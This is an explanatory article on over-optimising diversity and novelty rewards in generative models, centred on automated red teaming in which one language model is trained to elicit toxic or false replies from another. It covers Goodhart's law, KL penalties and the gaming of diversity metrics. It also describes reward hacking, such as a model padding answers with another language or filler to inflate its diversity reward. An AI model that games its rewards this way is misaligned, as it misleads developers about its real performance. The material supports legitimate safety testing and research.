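# Over-optimising diversity and novelty rewards in generative models

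## Why diversity is rewarded and how the reward can fail

Generative models learn from a large body of examples to produce text, images, molecules or other content. Developers often add a second stage of training, in which a program scores the model's outputs and the model is adjusted to produce more like those that scored well. Models trained this way tend to repeat themselves, so some developers also reward variety. They add a diversity score, which measures how different a set of outputs are from one another, or a novelty reward, which is given to a single output for differing from earlier ones. Both are proxies for something harder to measure, and a model can raise either one by producing gibberish, drifting off topic or rewording one idea many times, while getting worse at its main task.

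It is easiest to see why variety matters in red teaming, where testers search for inputs that make a model behave badly so that its developers can fix the faults. Finding the same fault a thousand times gives the developers only one thing to fix. Searching by hand is slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to do the searching in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*.

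### The red-teaming loop

The generator writes a test prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. That estimate is the quality score, because the generator's job is to elicit offensive answers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts whose answers the classifier scores above a set threshold. Perez and colleagues built both the generator and the target from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They built the classifier from a much smaller version of Gopher and trained it on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

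Toxicity counts as success here only if it appears in the target's reply, where it reveals a fault. In ordinary generation, such as writing stories or answering customers, developers penalise toxicity, and the quality score measures how good, correct or safe the output is.

Reinforcement learning uses these scores to train the generator. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution. After each batch of prompts, the algorithm raises the probability of the choices that led to above-average scores and lowers the probability of the others. This training doesn't require correct answers for the model to copy.

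Left alone, this process can carry the generator a long way from normal language. Developers usually hold it back with a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities depart from those of a reference model, typically the generator as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence behind the penalty compares, for each output the generator writes, the probability the generator now gives it with the probability the reference gave it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The training then maximises

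E[quality − β·KL]

where E is the average over the generator's outputs and β sets the price of departing from the reference.

For example, suppose quality is scored from 0 to 1, and the reference model would write a certain question once in a million tries. A generator that writes only that question has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty is 1.38, which is more than the highest possible quality score. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.14, so writing only that question beats leaving the generator untrained if it raises average quality by more than 0.14.

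### What happened when only success paid

Perez and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. Their loss weighted the penalty by α and the reinforcement-learning term by 1 − α, which is equivalent to setting β to α/(1 − α). They tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, which correspond to β values of roughly 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. They measured variety mainly with Self-BLEU, which compares each question's wording with that of others in a sample and records the closest match, so a lower score means more variety. They also measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique.

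| Source of the questions | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with a simple instruction, no further training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Generator fine-tuned on questions that had succeeded | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
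| Paid human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the KL weight α at 0.3, the generator succeeded more than eleven times as often as the untrained one, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. It had collapsed, meaning it had converged on a few nearly identical outputs that score well. Most of the loss of diversity came between α = 0.4 and α = 0.35, where the share of unique sequences fell from 60.5% to 33.3%, so even a small change in the KL weight can cause collapse.

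The top row may be more useful than the fifth to someone who wants to repair the target. The untrained generator wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them led to failures. That gave the researchers 18,444 failures, which they could sort into clusters and trace to different weaknesses. The 42.3% in the fifth row could be mostly one weakness found repeatedly. Self-BLEU compares wording rather than faults, so it can't show whether this is the case. The paper's other measures ranked the 280-billion-parameter methods in the same order, but they also count words.

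The form of the reward probably added to the pressure. Perez and colleagues rewarded the generator with −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. Going from 90% to 99% certainty therefore raises the reward as much as going from 0 to 90%, even though the fault has already been found at 90%. *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later red-teaming method, makes the same criticism, that strictly maximising the unsafe score puts too much weight on success and sacrifices diversity.

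### A wish about sets, paid one output at a time

Collapse is largely a consequence of the objective. The designer wants many distinct, valid outputs, but the reward scores each output separately and training maximises the average score. An average can never exceed its largest member, so without a KL penalty it is optimal for the generator to produce only its highest-scoring output. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is equally good, and the objective does not favour an even mixture over a lopsided one.

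In practice the training does not even leave ties alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out an idealised case in which a model simply picks among finished outputs. Write p for an output's current probability and a for its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then for any two outputs i and j,

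rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ.

The probability multiplies the advantage, so when two outputs are equally good and better than average, the more common one is reinforced more. Suppose two outputs each have a reward of 1, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and all other outputs have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.5, both advantages are 0.5, and the right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10, so the more common output's lead grows even though it is no better. This effect requires some worse outputs, because if every output had the same reward, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. Real language models share parameters across outputs and train on noisy samples, so the equation describes a tendency and does not predict any particular run.

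How far the KL penalty helps depends on its size. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the generator that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. In the notation used here, it gives each output a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(quality/β).

Every output that the reference model could write keeps some probability, but that probability can be tiny, so the paper's conclusion that the generator cannot collapse onto a narrow set is true only in a strict sense. If the reference model writes two outputs equally often and their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.8, the better one becomes 2.7 times as common as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as common at β = 0.01. In the second case, a sample of a thousand outputs will almost certainly not contain the worse one. When the two scores are equal, the formula keeps the outputs in the same proportion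 as in the reference model, so the penalty can preserve inherited variety but creates none among equally good outputs.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whichever algorithm is used for training. This happens under ordinary conditions; the abstract names weak regularisation and equal, verifiable rewards. Sinha and colleagues make the milder claim that the KL penalty opposes the pressure to collapse but needs careful tuning to prevent it.

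A designer who checks only single outputs will miss all this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on silent measurement failures, describes such a run, in which the reward improves, the KL divergence settles, and every output that anyone inspects is good. The failure shows only in properties of the whole collection, such as its variety or the range of tasks it covers, which standard training dashboards leave out. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore sets its goal for a group of responses to the same prompt, which should together be good, diverse and free of redundancy.

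A training algorithm has to credit individual outputs, so the designer must turn the goal of a diverse set into rewards for each output. A novelty reward is one way to do this. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) proposed curiosity-driven red teaming, which relies on such a reward. Rewarding novelty requires a formula for "different", and that formula is a proxy, meaning a measurable score that stands in for what the designer wants.

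### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart formulated the best-known warning about proxies in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimisation, the machine-learning form of this problem, means training on a proxy past the point where improving the proxy still improves what the designer wants.

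People noticed the effect in language models long before anyone measured it properly, because measuring it takes a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. This model had 6 billion parameters, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its gold score, which they did not use to train it.

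The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning the gold curve fitted

gold score = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL,

and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve comes back down to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond there the formula rates the optimised model below the one the researchers started with. The same pattern, with a slightly different formula, appeared when they skipped training altogether and just had the model write n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best. Reinforcement learning is therefore not the culprit. Selecting hard on the proxy is enough.

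Larger proxies and those trained on more data withstood more optimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The most worrying finding for designers is that, in this experiment, a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping early. The run settled at an earlier point on the same curve, with the same gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

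None of these runs used a diversity reward, so applying the curve to diversity scores is an inference. It is a modest one, because a diversity score is also an imperfect proxy and training optimises it in the same way. However, the experiment gives no basis for predicting where the peak would be for a diversity score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model also over-optimise, and that the same formula fits them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

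Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the designer allows. The safe KL allowance therefore grows only with the logarithm of M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles it and raises the attainable gain by about 40%.

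Over-optimising a proxy can waste effort or do damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the first form weak and the second strong, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning the proxy's rare, large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that if extreme errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some generators can reach arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty, the standard defence, while doing no better than the base model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is encouraging for similar quality scores. The designer of a diversity score can rule out arbitrarily high reward by using a formula with a fixed maximum, but the score can still be wrong anywhere up to that maximum.

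Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways a proxy can fail. In the regressional variant, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. If the true value and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain on the proxy is noise. This alone would make progress slower than it looks, but it would never make the true value fall. So Gao and colleagues attribute the falling half of their curve mainly to the extremal variant, in which optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The causal variant covers interventions that change the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. The usual example is the possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

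### Three reasons why quality falls when variety rises

If adding a diversity reward raises the diversity score and lowers the quality score, the model may or may not have over-optimised the reward. The remedy depends on what happened.

More variety may mean lower average quality even when both are measured perfectly, in which case no variant of Goodhart's law applies. For example, a question might have five distinct answers with qualities of 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.60 and 0.55. A generator that spreads itself evenly over the best three has an average quality 0.01 lower than one that repeats the best answer. If it covers all five, its average is about 0.16 lower. The designer has to decide whether the variety added by the fourth and fifth answers is worth that loss. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a trade-off that looks like this one: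 the variety of a model's answers kept declining without a KL penalty, and adding one preserved more variety but reduced accuracy on the training problems.

But a trade-off between success and diversity in one method may not apply to others. Perez and colleagues also tried giving a 7-billion-parameter generator earlier successful questions as examples, instead of training it. Its success rate rose from 4.3% to 13.4%, about what reinforcement learning achieved at α = 0.4, while the diversity of its questions barely changed (Self-BLEU went from 32.5 to 33.7). However, the share of its questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, which matters if the aim is to find out how the target treats polite users.

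In other runs the diversity score rises without any increase in real variety. Suppose the score is the share of unique three-word sequences. A generator that strings random words together will get close to 100%, well above the 70.5% that fluent questions earned in the table, but a developer learns nothing from the results. This is a clear case of the extremal variant, because new word sequences usually come with new content in ordinary sentences but not in random strings. A generator that repeats one question with a different meaningless ending each time is closer to the causal variant, since it changes what the formula counts without changing the substance. Lowering the weight on such a score reduces the damage, but only a better score will reward the variety the designer wanted.

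The remaining possibility is a gamed quality score. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A reward model can learn to reward length from data in which longer answers were usually better, and continue to reward it past the point where it helps, which is the extremal variant again. If length and quality were correlated only because informative answers tend to be long, the causal variant describes the failure better. In red teaming, the equivalent is a harmless reply that the classifier marks as toxic. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, and training will push the generator towards the replies they misclassify. The quality score then stays high while fewer real faults are found, and the run looks successful to a designer who checks only the two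 scores. Exposing the problem takes a held-out judge, meaning a classifier or human rater whose scores the generator was not trained on.

The adversarial variant, in which a model actively manipulates the proxy, is harder to apply here. Gao and colleagues did not expect it in their own experiments because they thought the models were too weak. Selection on a faulty score produces all the examples above, even if the generator has no aims of its own.

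A diversity reward can make the quality score easier to game, even when the diversity score is sound. It rewards the generator for moving away from common outputs, which make up most of the quality classifier's training examples. The more unusual the text becomes, the less certain it is that the classifier judges it correctly. When a run shows more variety at an unchanged success rate, the generator may have found new faults in the target or new mistakes in the classifier.

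## Choosing a diversity measure and knowing how it can be gamed

Choosing a diversity formula means deciding which differences count. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, distinguish diversity of form (how a text puts something) from diversity of content (what it tells the reader). In their example, someone asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies includes "everything", "nothing" and a question about why the person cares. Another set has five differently worded replies that all mean "not much". A designer looking for new faults or new ideas wants variety of content, but the measures that are easiest to compute give both sets about the same score.

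### Counting shared word sequences

Self-BLEU, the main measure in Perez and colleagues' experiments, compares wording. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEUₖ(x, R) is roughly the share of the k-word sequences in text x that also occur in a set of reference texts R (the full formula also adjusts for length). Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references:

Self-BLEUₖ = average over all texts x of BLEUₖ(x, all the other texts).

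The question "what makes the sky blue" contains four word pairs. Three of them ("what makes", "makes the" and "the sky") also appear in "what makes the sea blue" or "why does the sky look blue", so its overlap with those two questions is 0.75 for k = 2. *DiveR-CT* averages this overlap over sequences of two to five words and subtracts the result from 1, so that a higher number means more variety. Hong and colleagues make the same comparison between each new output and everything the generator has written before, and use the negative of the score as a novelty reward.

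The measure does not account for meaning. "For what reason is daylight overhead azure" shares no word pair with the first question, so it counts as entirely new. "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" overlap heavily, despite their opposite meanings. A generator can therefore raise the score by using synonyms, adding filler or changing language.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a model game its diversity reward in competition mathematics. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward that depended on correctness and on the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer to the same problem. The model often raised that share by writing in another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. On average it solved 22.5% of problems at the first attempt,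 against 23.4% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its chance of getting at least one right answer in 128 attempts was slightly higher, at 54.5% against 53.4%. The gaming therefore did little damage in this case, though it also produced little useful variety.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs:

H = −Σ p(x)·log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of output x and the sum runs over all outputs. To raise it, a designer can add an entropy bonus, which pays each output −log p(x), so less probable outputs earn more. A generator that writes four questions equally often has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. The figure is the same whether the questions cover four topics or differ only in their punctuation.

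A generator can easily earn this entropy bonus by adding filler. Suppose it always asks the same question but follows it with ten meaningless words, each chosen at random from two equally likely options. The filler adds 10·log 2, or about 6.9, to the entropy, which is the same bonus the generator would get for choosing evenly among 1,024 unrelated questions with no filler.

Hong and colleagues found that raising diversity with a higher sampling temperature (a setting that makes improbable words more likely) or an entropy bonus barely increased coverage of the effective prompts. They argue that a small set of dissimilar prompts can look diverse while most of the prompts that would expose a fault remain untried. An entropy bonus also doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so a generator can keep the same spread over the same outputs for a whole run and receive the full bonus every time. They therefore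 added rewards that compare each prompt with earlier ones.

### Distances between embeddings

To get closer to meaning, designers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It can fall to −1. The most common diversity score built on it is the mean cosine distance:

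mean distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

If two of three texts are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9 and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, the average similarity is 0.37 and the mean distance is 0.63.

Mean pairwise distance doesn't show how the texts are grouped. If 100 outputs consist of just two texts, each repeated 50 times, with a similarity of 0 between them, the mean distance is 0.505. A set of 100 different texts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5 scores only 0.5, although almost any designer would prefer it. A generator can exploit this by alternating between two or three very dissimilar texts.

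*The Vendi Score* (2022) offers a measure that separates these cases. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n texts, with 1s on the diagonal, and computes

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ·log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarity table divides into independent directions. The formula is the exponential of an entropy, and the result reads as an effective number of different texts. A hundred copies of one text score 1, and a hundred texts with no similarity at all score 100. The two texts repeated 50 times each score 2, while the hundred moderately different texts score about 19.

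The Vendi score is still only as good as the similarities in the table K. If K compares word sequences, paraphrases count as different texts. If K compares embeddings, the embedding model's mistakes affect the score, so a hundred strings of gibberish would get a top score if their embeddings happened to be far apart. The measure also gives little weight to rare outputs. For example, 99 copies of one text plus a single unrelated text score only 1.06. That is reasonable for judging a chatbot's typical behaviour, but a red team may care a great deal about a single unusual prompt.

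### A learned judgement of meaning

Instead of measuring distance, a designer can train a classifier to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Li and colleagues give each answer in a group of n a score equal to the share of the others that differ from it in meaning:

diversity of yᵢ = (1/(n − 1))·Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the other answers,

where d is 1 if the classifier judges the meanings different and 0 otherwise. In their example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Those two each score 2/3, because two of the three other jokes differ from them. The remaining jokes score 1. Swapping synonyms earns nothing as long as the classifier recognises the paraphrase.

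This measure doesn't capture how different two answers are. Two answers that barely count as different get the same reward as two with nothing in common, so the easiest strategy is to change an answer just enough for the classifier to call it different. That boundary can be unclear. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model is asked four times for a single shop that sells leather wallets, and it names the same brand twice with different reasons. Li and colleagues regard those answers as meaningfully distinct, but a shopper who wanted four suggestions would count three. The classifier also can't keep the generator on topic, because an irrelevant answer differs in meaning from a relevant one.

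The boundary also depends on who labelled the classifier's training data. Humans labelled the data for general requests, but another language model labelled the pairs of mathematics solutions. A generator trained on the mathematics score is therefore learning to produce solutions that this model would label as different.

### Why average novelty stops working

A novelty reward needs a rule for comparing a new output with many earlier ones. Hong and colleagues measured each new prompt's similarity to every earlier one, and *DiveR-CT* argues that this signal weakens as the number of earlier prompts grows.

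Suppose the generator has written 10,000 prompts and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. It then writes that prompt another 100 times. The average similarity to the history becomes

(10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1) / 10,100 ≈ 0.109.

After a hundred exact repeats, the prompt still looks almost as novel as it did at first. The generator would have to repeat it 8,000 times to bring the average to 0.5. Real histories can be longer. Each run in DiveR-CT's main experiments produced 512,000 prompts, and with a history of that size, it would take more than 5,000 repeats to bring the average even to 0.109.

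An appendix to *DiveR-CT* makes the argument general. Take the reward to be minus the average similarity to t earlier outputs, and suppose the next output is nearly identical to the last, with a similarity of 1 − ε. The change in reward from one to the next then lies between

−(2 − ε)/(t + 1) and ε/(t + 1).

When t is 10,000, a near-copy can lose at most about 0.0002. In the example above, the first repeat loses 0.00009. The proof shows that the penalty for repetition shrinks towards zero, but not that a run will get stuck, since the other rewards also influence the generator. As printed, Hong and colleagues' formula adds up the similarities, whereas DiveR-CT averages them, but at any given moment both versions rank candidate prompts in the same order.

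The same weakness can be seen geometrically. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average cosine similarity between a new prompt and the history is the dot product of the new prompt's vector with the average of the old vectors. The reward therefore depends on the history only through that average, regardless of where the old prompts cluster or which regions they leave empty. The prompt with the highest reward is always the one that points furthest from the average, and the average moves slowly. This fits DiveR-CT's plots, in which the embeddings from curiosity-driven runs stretch mostly in one direction, although a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in an embedding.

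The remedy in *DiveR-CT* is to look only at the k most similar earlier outputs:

novelty reward = −(average cosine similarity to the k nearest neighbours), with k = 16.

In the example, all 16 neighbours start with a similarity of 0.1. One repeat raises the average to 0.16 and eight raise it to 0.55. After 16, every neighbour is an exact copy, the average is 1, and the generator has to produce something different. The word-overlap reward penalises repetition sooner, because BLEU counts a match anywhere in the references, so one earlier copy is enough for full overlap.

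A nearest-neighbour measure ignores everything beyond the first 16 neighbours, so a prompt in a gap between two familiar topics can score as high as one on an entirely new topic. Meaningless endings can still raise the score if they shift the embedding, but each ending stops working after a few uses, so the generator must keep producing new ones.

### Did the remedy help?

*DiveR-CT* compared the two rules, along with using a single neighbour, in runs with nearly equal attack success rates of 68% to 69%. Its training method holds success near a chosen level instead of maximising it, which makes the comparison cleaner. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs, and higher values mean more diversity in every column. The Vendi scores are all below 1, the minimum by definition, so the researchers must have rescaled them.

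| Neighbours in the reward | Mean semantic distance | Semantic Vendi | Word-sequence Vendi | 1 − Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.834 ± 0.024 |
| All history | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 | 0.896 ± 0.055 | 0.792 ± 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.113 ± 0.001 | 0.899 ± 0.071 | 0.837 ± 0.015 |

The all-history reward, which rewards mean semantic distance almost directly, produced the highest value of that measure but lower values than the 16-neighbour reward on the other three. Over-optimising a diversity proxy would produce this pattern. For example, a few widely separated clusters of prompts would raise the mean distance without raising the effective number of texts.

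But these differences are too small relative to their standard errors to be conclusive. The gain in mean distance is 0.020, with a standard error of about 0.025, and the loss in word-sequence Vendi score is 0.068, with a standard error of about 0.057. Three runs of each version could easily produce gaps of this size by chance, so DiveR-CT's statement that the all-history version "significantly sacrifices" the other measures is too strong. Also, two of the three measures that fell compare wording, and a drop in varied wording needn't mean a drop in varied content.

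In a second comparison, the researchers put the 16-neighbour reward into Hong and colleagues' method, and all four diversity measures rose, including mean semantic distance (from 0.355 to 0.387). If optimising the average simply traded real variety for mean distance, the neighbour reward should have lowered mean distance. But the two versions had somewhat different success rates and different weights on success, and the errors are again large. The argument from the formula is a better reason to prefer nearest neighbours than either experiment is.

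### Which measures agree with people

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures by making sets of texts whose diversity they controlled and checking whether each measure ranked them correctly. They used three tasks: ending a short story, replying to an online comment and continuing a three-word opening.

In the first test, a language model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the second, people wrote five responses to the same context, making the content as different as possible, then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times. Each task had 100 sets with varied content and 100 in which only the wording varied. The table shows rank correlations for stories, replies and openings, in that order, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation.

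| Measure | Agreement with temperature | Agreement with content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique word sequences | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 |
| Human ratings of the whole set | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 |

Measures that count words did best on the temperature test and worst on the content test. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes wording, so a researcher who validates a measure by raising the temperature will tend to pick one that counts words. On the content test for replies, the best possible cut-off on the word-sequence measure sorted 67% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Embeddings reached 79% and human raters 81%, though the human advantage was larger on the other two tasks.

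They also observed that people can easily vary form without varying content but can hardly do the reverse. A very low score on a word-based measure is therefore good evidence of collapse, but a high score is weak evidence of useful variety.

Human ratings are also biased. In pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so the researchers asked for a quality rating first, then told raters to ignore quality when judging diversity. Raters also struggled with sets of more than ten responses, which is a problem for anyone judging a run that produces hundreds of thousands. Asking people to rate the similarity of each pair cost three times as much as asking about the whole set, and the ratings agreed less well with temperature (0.74 against 0.81, on the one task where the researchers tried it).

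Language models can do some of this work. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that diversity ratings from a language model reached 80.6% accuracy against expert annotators. Such a model is useful for screening, but it disagrees with the experts about one time in five.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of embedding measures so far. The researchers tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items with known structure, without using human ratings. They varied one property at a time: the number of categories (variety), how evenly items fell into them (balance) and how far apart the categories lay (disparity). Some sets were simulated points and others were texts with Wikipedia topic labels. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three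 properties. Graph entropy, which the researchers calculate from a network linking the texts' embeddings, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest property to detect, and the properties were harder to detect in real text than in simulated points.

These results are a good reason not to rely on mean distance alone. They are weaker evidence of how the measures would behave in training, because nobody had optimised the texts against them. A designer should therefore keep at least one good measure out of the reward and use it only for evaluation.

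### Diversity of prompts and diversity of replies

In red teaming, the designer must also choose which texts to compare, such as the prompts or the target model's replies. A generator rewarded for varied prompts can reword one attack and keep exposing the same fault. If the reward is for varied replies, the generator can settle on a few open-ended prompts that make the target ramble, since even one such prompt can draw many different replies.

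Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, say they rewarded a generator for drawing harmful replies and for the cosine distance between prompts in the same training batch, as embedded by the target model. Hong and colleagues describe the same method as rewarding diverse replies, and they used it as a baseline under that description. In their experiments it did not make the prompts diverse. They say the generator had no incentive to find new prompts, because it could earn the reward with prompts it had already used many times, as long as they drew varied replies. This is a sound warning about rewarding diversity in replies, but it may not be a fair test of Casper and colleagues' method.

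In Casper and colleagues' experiments, removing the diversity term led to collapse. When the aim was to elicit toxic text from GPT-2-xl, the generator wrote prompts made almost entirely of two ordinary words, and none of the replies were toxic. With the term, an average of 31% were toxic, compared with under 1% of the target's unprompted sentences. When the aim was to elicit false statements from a version of GPT-3, the generator without the term wrote exactly the same prompt in 61 of 100 samples. So the diversity reward helped the generator find successful prompts as well as keep them varied.

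The variety it produced was still limited. In the toxicity experiment, the researchers noticed that the replies covered more topics than the prompts did, and they acknowledge some remaining collapse. A term that compares prompts only within a batch allows this, because the generator can write the same assortment in every batch and be rewarded each time. Measuring prompts and replies separately would show which of the two is varied, though neither measurement counts faults directly.

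### Counting only the outputs that work

One way to stop gibberish from inflating a diversity score is to leave out failed prompts. *DiveR-CT* and Hong and colleagues both calculate their reported diversity only over successful prompts, so random strings that get harmless replies don't count towards it.

Measuring diversity only among successful outputs fails when the classifier that judges success accepts bad ones. Casper and colleagues repeated their false-statement experiment with a classifier trained on an existing collection of true and false claims, keeping the diversity term in the reward throughout. The classifier labelled 95% of the replies false, but they showed no apparent tendency to be false, and many described violent events without making any claim that could be true or false. A diversity score restricted to successes would have counted nearly all of these replies. A classifier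 trained on the target model's own statements, with a third label for text that was neither true nor false, led the generator to political prompts and to replies that looked more like real misinformation.

Filtering also leaves sets of very different sizes, which can distort the comparison. In *DiveR-CT*, the untrained generator succeeded about once in a thousand prompts. The mean semantic distance among its successes was 0.018, lower than the 0.031 of a generator that had collapsed under ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the untrained generator's wording was far more varied. The lower figure may reflect how few successes there were to compare. Comparing equally large samples of successful outputs from each run, and reporting how many successes each run had, would remove one source of doubt.

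## Adding quality and diversity with fixed weights

The simplest way to use a diversity measure in training is to add it to the quality score:

reward = q + w·d,

where q is the output's quality score, d is its diversity score or novelty reward, and w is a weight that the designer fixes before training. The weight works as an exchange rate. At w = 0.5, an output can lose 0.1 of quality, gain 0.2 of diversity and earn the same reward.

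Here is an invented example of three prompts from a red-teaming run, with both scores running from 0 to 1.

| Output | q | d | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.6 | Reward at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeated and effective | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| B: new and effective | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| C: new but gibberish | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The designer would choose B. It scores higher than A when 0.8 + 0.5w is greater than 0.95 + 0.1w, which requires w to be above 0.375, and higher than C when w is below 1. Training favours repetition if w is below 0.375 and gibberish if w is above 1.

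The best weight also changes during training, because d falls as the generator repeats an output. Suppose w is 0.8 and the generator repeats B until its d drops from 0.5 to 0.2. B's reward falls from 1.20 to 0.96, as intended, but C now has the highest reward of the three, at 1.10, so the weight that favoured B at the start of the run now favours gibberish. New gibberish is always easy to find, so the outputs that replace C will keep a d close to 1, while new effective prompts get harder to find.

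The weight can also become too small. When the novelty reward is averaged over the whole history, a repeat lowers it less as the run goes on, so a weight that prevented repetition early may not prevent it later.

Some compromises never score highest, whatever the weight. A fourth prompt with a q of 0.55 and a d of 0.7 would need w above 1.25 to beat B and below 0.83 to beat C, so a designer who liked that balance couldn't get it by adjusting w.

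### The objective of curiosity-driven red teaming

Curiosity-driven red teaming, the method of Hong and colleagues, is an additive reward with several terms. In the notation used here, the generator maximises the average of

q − β·KL − λ_E·log π(x) + λ_B·(word novelty) + λ_C·(semantic novelty),

where π(x) is the probability that the generator gives to its prompt x.

| Term | What raises the reward | Weight |
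|---|---|---|
| Quality, q | A higher predicted probability that the target's reply is toxic | 1 |
| KL penalty | Staying close to the generator as it stood before training | β = 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus, −log π(x) | Writing prompts to which the generator gives a low probability | λ_E = 0.01 |
| Word novelty | Sharing few word sequences with earlier prompts | λ_B = 1.0 |
| Semantic novelty | Having embeddings unlike those of earlier prompts | λ_C = 1.0 |

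In tests on models that follow instructions, they added a penalty for gibberish.

Hong and colleagues added the entropy bonus to counter collapse and to pull the generator away from the reference model, which they consider useful when the reference model is bad at red teaming. The novelty rewards compare new prompts with earlier ones, which the entropy bonus does not do.

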